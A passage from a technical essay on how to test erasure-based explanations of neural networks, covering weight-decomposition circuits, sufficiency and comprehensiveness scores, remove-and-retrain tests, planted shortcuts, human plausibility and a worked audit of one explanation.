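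The decomposition also failed to withstand stronger attacks. Its divergence from the original model rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial optimisation to 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues think that complete robustness would be too strict a requirement, but that much more robustness than this is possible.

This takes a lot of computation for such a small model. The network that predicts the importances has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it explains. Training took 400,000 steps on about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model, with three adversarial updates at every step. Each pruned circuit then took another 2,000 to 4,000 steps. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, describe scaling such decompositions to large models as costly and risky. Their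 version decomposes only what the model uses for chosen inputs and puts everything else in a single component. They report that it recovers reproducible circuits in language models, including one for a task as broad as writing CSS, the language for styling web pages.

The adversarial requirement reduces hindsight bias but does not remove it. For the digits 8, 8, 8, 1, 1, 3, ordinary subset erasure keeps a single 8. If an optimiser can restore deleted digits, one 8 is no longer enough, because restoring the two 1s changes the answer. Two 8s also fail, so the smallest subset that works is all three 8s. That subset still omits the 1s, which the network also counted.

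The pruned circuits for "her" have the same gap. The search rewards a high probability for the correct word, even one higher than the model's own. With everything else removed, the 150 subcomponents give "her" a probability of 1.000, but the full model gives it 0.586. Together, the discarded subcomponents must have favoured other words, and the model used them to reach 0.586. Requiring the circuit to reproduce the model's full set of probabilities, as the training of the decomposition does, would make these subcomponents harder to discard.

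Redundancy is a problem under either objective. In the invented network with four units, suppose the optimiser can scale each dropped unit to anything between zero and its full value. Keeping $A$, $C$ and $D$ is enough, because $B$ agrees with $A$ at any scale and the clip function removes the difference. As with zero ablation, the result includes two constants that the network relies on and only one of the two units that carry the answer. Bushnaq and colleagues' method might avoid this if $A$ and $B$ belonged to the same weight matrix, because a single subcomponent could then contain both, but it could not if they were in different layers.

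Bushnaq and colleagues' bracket circuit contains a real counterpart to $C$. Ablating one subcomponent in the last attention layer almost destroys the prediction, while ablating all the layer's other outputs in the circuit only lowers the probability from 0.547 to 0.498. They suspect that this subcomponent mainly sets the typical size of the activations. They say that working with weights avoids having to choose a replacement value for activations. But a mask of zero sets a subcomponent's contribution to the layer's output to zero, which carries the same risk as zero ablation.

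## Testing whether an erasure explanation is right

Explanations are hard to check because researchers don't already know which inputs the network relied on. If they did, they would not need an explanation. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) starts from this difficulty. Researchers usually work around it by removing the parts that the explanation ranks highest and measuring how much the prediction changes, so the test itself relies on erasure.

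### Grading removal by removal

An explanation found by removal can do well on a removal test simply because the two procedures match. In an extreme case, *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) searches for small sets of words that preserve a language model's prediction. Every set it returns is sufficient by definition, so the sufficiency score cannot separate good sets from bad ones. Another common test checks whether the importance values add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the original input and the baseline. Integrated gradients has this property by design, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that such methods pass the test trivially.

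Milder forms of this problem are common. Parallel local search chooses subsets using the same score that is later used to evaluate them. Pham and colleagues found that each of their scores favoured the method that removed words in the same way as the score did.

*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still grades LIME and a Shapley method by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, because these two measures rated the more faithful explanations better when Chan and colleagues compared them with four others. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), that comparison counted how often a measure rated a faithful explanation better than a random one. This is useful evidence, but the test is easy to pass, and a measure that passes it can still rank two serious methods in the wrong order.

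It is sensible to report tests with both the replacement value that the explanation method used and a different one. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, point out that most attribution methods define importance relative to a baseline, so a test with another baseline can be biased against them. If a method measures what happens when a zero vector replaces "superb", a test with the mask token measures something else. But a test that also uses the zero vector cannot reveal the side effects of zero vectors.

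### Why strange inputs give good scores

Hase and colleagues ran the same random search on ordinary networks and on networks whose counterfactual training included incomplete texts. The table gives the scores in percentage points.

| Dataset | Sufficiency: ordinary, counterfactual (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness: ordinary, counterfactual (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | −1.54, 15.38 | 87.36, 84.63 |
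| BoolQ | −0.58, −2.51 | 55.78, 31.62 |
| Medical trial reports | −17.05, −12.69 | 42.81, 26.48 |
| Fact-checking | −1.51, −1.24 | 32.47, 18.84 |
| MultiRC | −7.42, −5.97 | 35.29, 22.19 |

Comprehensiveness was worse on every dataset after counterfactual training, by up to 24.16 points. Sufficiency was 16.92 points worse on SNLI and changed much less on the other datasets.

Searches find extreme confidence more easily on unfamiliar inputs because the network's errors there are larger. Suppose a network gives a full review 0.95 and should give every fragment of a certain length 0.6. Ordinary training does not control the outputs for fragments, so suppose they have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of 1,000 fragments will then get about 0.92 and the lowest about 0.28. A search for sufficiency finds a drop of only 0.03, and a search for comprehensiveness finds a drop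 of 0.67, although the correct drop for every fragment is 0.35. If training on fragments reduces the standard deviation to 0.03, the two drops become 0.25 and 0.45. Both scores get worse because the most extreme errors the search can find are smaller.

Unfamiliar inputs can also change which method scores better. Anchors had better sufficiency than LIME on the ordinary SNLI networks (11.93 against 20.00, where lower is better) but worse sufficiency on the counterfactually trained ones (30.96 against 27.08).

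Errors on strange inputs may not account for the whole change, because the comparison involves different networks. A network trained with missing words may learn to rely on the remaining ones, so that removing a few words actually does less damage. This could explain some of the fall in comprehensiveness, but not the SNLI sufficiency result, since a network that makes better use of fragments should not lose more confidence when it sees one. A more likely cause of that result is that the network was overconfident on fragments before the training.

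### A different replacement, a different winner

Researchers who work with images mostly use two tests, deletion and insertion. Deletion replaces an image's pixels in order of importance and adds up the network's output for the class after each step, so a low total is good. Insertion starts with every pixel replaced and restores them in the same order, so a high total is good.

Picard and colleagues ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and the eleven replacements described earlier. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so a researcher could favour a particular method by choosing a replacement that suits it.

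They also prove that the best method depends on the replacement even for a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. When inputs are replaced with zeros, the best methods include occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input. When random noise is added to the pixels, the best are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. For example, if two pixels have weights of 3 and 1 and values of 1 and 5, setting them to zero lowers the output by 3 and 5, so the second matters more. Adding noise changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, so the first matters more.

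The insertion rankings were much more stable, but Picard and colleagues do not find this reassuring. On average, 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images that were far from anything in the training data, whereas most of the deletion score came from images that still resembled real ones. Insertion starts from an image with no real content, so it favours whichever method brings the network back to familiar inputs soonest. The rankings could therefore match across replacements and still not reflect how well each method identifies what the network uses on a complete photograph.

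As a compromise, they propose the network-specific replacement image described earlier. It eases the conflict between removing information and keeping the image realistic, but the resulting ranking may still be wrong. Blücher and colleagues had earlier tried to fix the scoring instead, but the rankings still varied when Picard and colleagues tested that fix with more methods and replacements.

### Removing and retraining

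In remove-and-retrain (ROAR), Hooker and colleagues train new networks on inputs that already contain the replacement, rather than looking for a harmless one.

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace a share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
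4. Repeat this for shares from 10 to 90 per cent, training five networks each time.
5. Compare the results with those for a random ranking and for a simple edge detector, neither of which depends on the network.

A good method should make accuracy fall faster than the random ranking does.

Retraining greatly changes the measured loss of accuracy. Replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.68 per cent to 0.5. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53 per cent, so most of the original fall was not due to lost information. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) kept retraining in its own version of the test because results without it were inconsistent across architectures and datasets.

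In the original tests on three image datasets, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals) did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which averages several noisy estimates, did worse than a single estimate. Only averaging the squares of the noisy estimates or taking their variance clearly beat the random ranking.

An artificial example in the same paper shows what the test measures. Each data point has 16 features, and its label depends on whether a hidden number $z$ is positive:

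$$x_i = 0.1\,a_i z + d_i\,\eta + 0.1\,\epsilon_i \qquad (i = 1, \dots, 16).$$

Only $a_1$ to $a_4$ are nonzero, so only four features contain information about $z$. All 16 features share the noise $\eta$, and each also has its own noise $\epsilon_i$. Hooker and colleagues ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. When they removed features in this order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until they began removing the informative features.

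Hooker and colleagues conclude that retraining gives the right answer, but the original model did use the twelve uninformative features. A linear model can estimate the shared noise from them and subtract it from the four informative ones, and least squares gives them nonzero weights for this purpose. Removing them prevents this subtraction, but a retrained model learns to cancel the noise with the features it has left. The fall in accuracy without retraining therefore reflects the original model's dependence on the removed features, while ROAR measures whether the remaining features are enough to predict the label. Li and colleagues found the same difference when they removed a dominant embedding dimension and retrained without losing accuracy.

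### What the new network can learn

Because ROAR measures how well a retrained network performs on the remaining data, it can give a correct explanation a poor score. Suppose every positive review contains both "superb" and "moving", but the network uses only "superb", so the correct explanation names that word. A network retrained without it will use "moving" instead, so accuracy will not change and the explanation will look worthless. Hooker and colleagues recognised that redundancy could cause this, though *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) says that they observed no such case in practice.

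The new network can also learn from the shape of the gap. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) describe a task in which the network decides whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good explanation marks the object, so removal leaves a blank patch on the same side, and the new network can read the answer from the patch. They separate the two sources of information as follows:

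$$I(x'; C) = I(C; x' \mid M) + I(C; M) - I(C; M \mid x').$$

Here $C$ is the class, $M$ is the mask, $x'$ is the altered image, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The left side determines how accurate the new network can be. The first term on the right is the information about the class in the remaining pixels once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information about the class in the mask alone. The third offsets the second, but it is zero if the mask is visible in the altered image, as it is with a uniform colour. In the left-or-right task with equally common classes, the remaining pixels contribute nothing and the mask contributes one bit, which is enough for perfect accuracy.

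Rong and colleagues fill the gaps with noisy blends of the surrounding pixels, which makes the mask harder to detect. They report that rankings then depend less on whether the most or the least important pixels are removed first, and that retraining hardly changes the results. Their version of the test, ROAD, therefore skips retraining and saves up to 99 per cent of the computation. Like blurring, however, blending may leave behind some of the evidence the test was supposed to remove.

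Cai and colleagues identify a further problem, which they call the Sign issue. Removing features from highest score to lowest leaves the negative ones in place, and these can reveal the class. In the counting network, 8s support a "yes" and 1s support a "no". Removing the supporting digits therefore leaves only 1s among the relevant digits of a "yes" sequence, and only 8s in a "no" sequence. A new network can learn that a remaining 1 means "yes" and a remaining 8 means "no". It will be right whenever either digit is left, so a perfect explanation would again look useless.

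Parts of the object itself can also get negative scores. If a patch of fur adds 1 to the logit for "dog" and 3 to the logit for "wolf", it is evidence of a dog in one sense, but it lowers the probability of "dog", so ROAR would leave it in the photograph.

### Keeping the important parts instead

One fix is to rank features by the absolute value of their scores, which would remove both the 8s and the 1s. Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test. They keep the highest-ranked features, remove the rest and retrain, so higher accuracy means a better explanation. An explanation then no longer has to find every useful feature in the data, including those the original network ignored.

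They also replace full retraining with fine-tuning. Their fastest version adjusts only the network's final layer, using 10 per cent of the data for 10 per cent of the epochs, which makes it about 100 times faster. Because the other layers stay fixed, the tested network is also closer to the one being explained.

Three gradient methods did worse than random under ROAR on three small image datasets when 90 per cent of the features were removed, which agrees with Hooker and colleagues' findings. Integrated gradients ranked first of the three methods on one dataset and last on another. When Cai and colleagues kept the important features instead of removing them, integrated gradients ranked first on all three datasets.

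They regard this as a success because there are theoretical reasons to prefer integrated gradients. The argument is partly circular, since they trust the test for producing the expected winner, and that winner uses the same baseline as the test. The ImageNet results are more persuasive because integrated gradients did hardly better than random on a transformer called SwinT, which shows that the test can produce results its designers didn't expect.

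In the reversed test, the mask can still reveal the class, but this now raises a method's score instead of lowering it. For example, a useless method could keep the left half of every image the network classifies as a cat and the right half of every image it classifies as a dog. A retrained network could then predict the label from which half is blank, and the method would score very well. Adjusting only the final layer makes this shortcut harder to learn but doesn't rule it out. Carter and colleagues' retraining on 5 per cent of the pixels has the same weakness.

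### Tests with a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by building a task in which they know what the network uses. The digit-counting and coloured-edge tasks, for example, exposed methods that dropped redundant evidence. Researchers can also plant a shortcut in real data, such as a word that appears only in positive reviews. After training, they check that moving the word changes the predictions, and then test whether the explanation method ranks it first. Bhalla and colleagues used this approach when they added patches of noise to chest X-rays.

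*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) uses partly synthetic text to compare how well four popular methods, in many configurations, find shortcuts known to control a model's predictions. Some configurations that earlier work had dismissed did better than those it had recommended. The paper presents this as a test for debugging, which is fair, because a method that misses a known shortcut is a poor choice for finding shortcuts.

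A method's success at finding a planted word is harder to generalise than its failure. A planted word is usually both necessary and sufficient, so leave-one-out, subset erasure and Shapley values should all find it. The test then doesn't measure how a method handles redundant evidence. Planting a word also changes the network, because training on data with an easy clue makes it less likely to learn the weaker clues it would otherwise have combined.

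A harder test would plant two words, each sufficient for the label. The researcher would have to check that the network responds to each word alone, since it may have learned only one. Even then, the network might not use the second word once it has detected the first. Showing that it uses both together requires evidence from inside the network, or a task such as counting that it can solve only by using both. Such evidence is easier to get from toy networks, but they are so small that a method's success on them may not carry over to a large language model.

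### Agreement with people

Many datasets include passages that people have marked as the reason for a label. An explanation that agrees with these passages is plausible, meaning that it makes sense to people. *UNIREX* (2021) measures plausibility by this agreement or by asking annotators whether an explanation makes sense, and measures faithfulness separately with the two erasure scores. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) also separates plausibility from faithfulness.

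The passages that annotators marked cannot be used to measure faithfulness, because the annotators never examined the network. If two networks classify a photograph as skin cancer, one from the mole and the other from the ruler beside it, a dermatologist would mark the mole in both cases. An explanation of the second network that highlights the mole would match this annotation perfectly but be wrong, and a faithful explanation, which highlights the ruler, would not match it at all.

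People are also unreliable at explaining their own choices. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes experimenters had secretly altered. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue, since a plausible explanation can persuade people whether or not it is true.

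Human annotations are useful once other evidence supports the explanation. If the explanation then disagrees with the annotations, this suggests that the network relies on something people consider irrelevant. Without that evidence, either the network or the explanation could be at fault.

### Checking a single explanation

The retraining tests evaluate a method over a whole dataset. A single explanation of one prediction has to be tested mainly with the two erasure scores, which can rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a network gives a review 0.95 for "positive" if it contains both words of "not bad" or both words of "never dull", and 0.5 otherwise. For a review with both phrases, an explanation that selects "not" and "bad" has a sufficiency of 0, the best possible, and a comprehensiveness of 0, the worst possible. One that selects "not" and "never" has the best possible comprehensiveness,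 0.45, and the worst possible sufficiency, also 0.45.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these scores test different claims, and that the purpose of the explanation should decide which one to use. In the United States, a lender that refuses a loan must give the principal reasons, and the rule's official interpretation does not allow it to omit any of them. A set of inputs can be sufficient for the decision yet omit a reason that another makes redundant, so a good sufficiency score alone would not justify the lender's list of reasons.

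In an invented example, a classifier gives 0.95 for "positive" to the review "The film has no weak scenes, superb acting and a moving ending", and an explanation names "superb" and "moving". The auditor computes both scores twice, once by switching words off in the attention mask and once by cutting them out, because the two methods have different side effects. The review's twelve words form 66 pairs, so the auditor can compare the named pair with all 65 others. A longer text would need a random sample of pairs. The auditor also repeats the test on five copies of the network trained from different random seeds.

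| Score and replacement | Named pair, audited network | Named pair, range over five copies | Other pairs, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency, attention mask | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Sufficiency, cutting | 0.05 | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Comprehensiveness, attention mask | 0.12 | 0.09 to 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Comprehensiveness, cutting | 0.41 | 0.06 to 0.44 | 0.04 |

The sufficiency scores agree, since the two words preserve the prediction far better than other pairs do, with both replacements and in every copy. If the explanation came from a search that optimised sufficiency with the attention mask, the score with that mask was bound to be good, so the support comes from the second replacement and the other copies.

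With the attention mask, comprehensiveness is low but consistently higher than for other word pairs. It is probably low because "no weak scenes" also supports "positive". To test this, the auditor can add "no" and "weak" to the explanation. If comprehensiveness rises to 0.42 while other sets of four words average 0.07, the original explanation was incomplete.

Cutting gives weaker evidence than the attention mask here, because the copies disagree widely. It leaves "The film has no weak scenes, acting and a ending", which a network could read as a list of things that the film lacks. The audited network's confidence does fall by 0.41 on that text, but part of the fall may come from the new meaning, so the figure is not good evidence that the network relies almost entirely on the two words.

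If cutting out the other pairs also lowered confidence by about 0.4, the fall would show only that the network handles shortened text poorly. If the copies' scores differed from one another under both replacements, the copies might have learned to use different words, or training might not have settled their outputs for incomplete reviews. Training copies on incomplete reviews could help distinguish these two explanations. But if the audited network consistently differs from its copies, the auditor should report that network's scores rather than the average, because that network made the decision.
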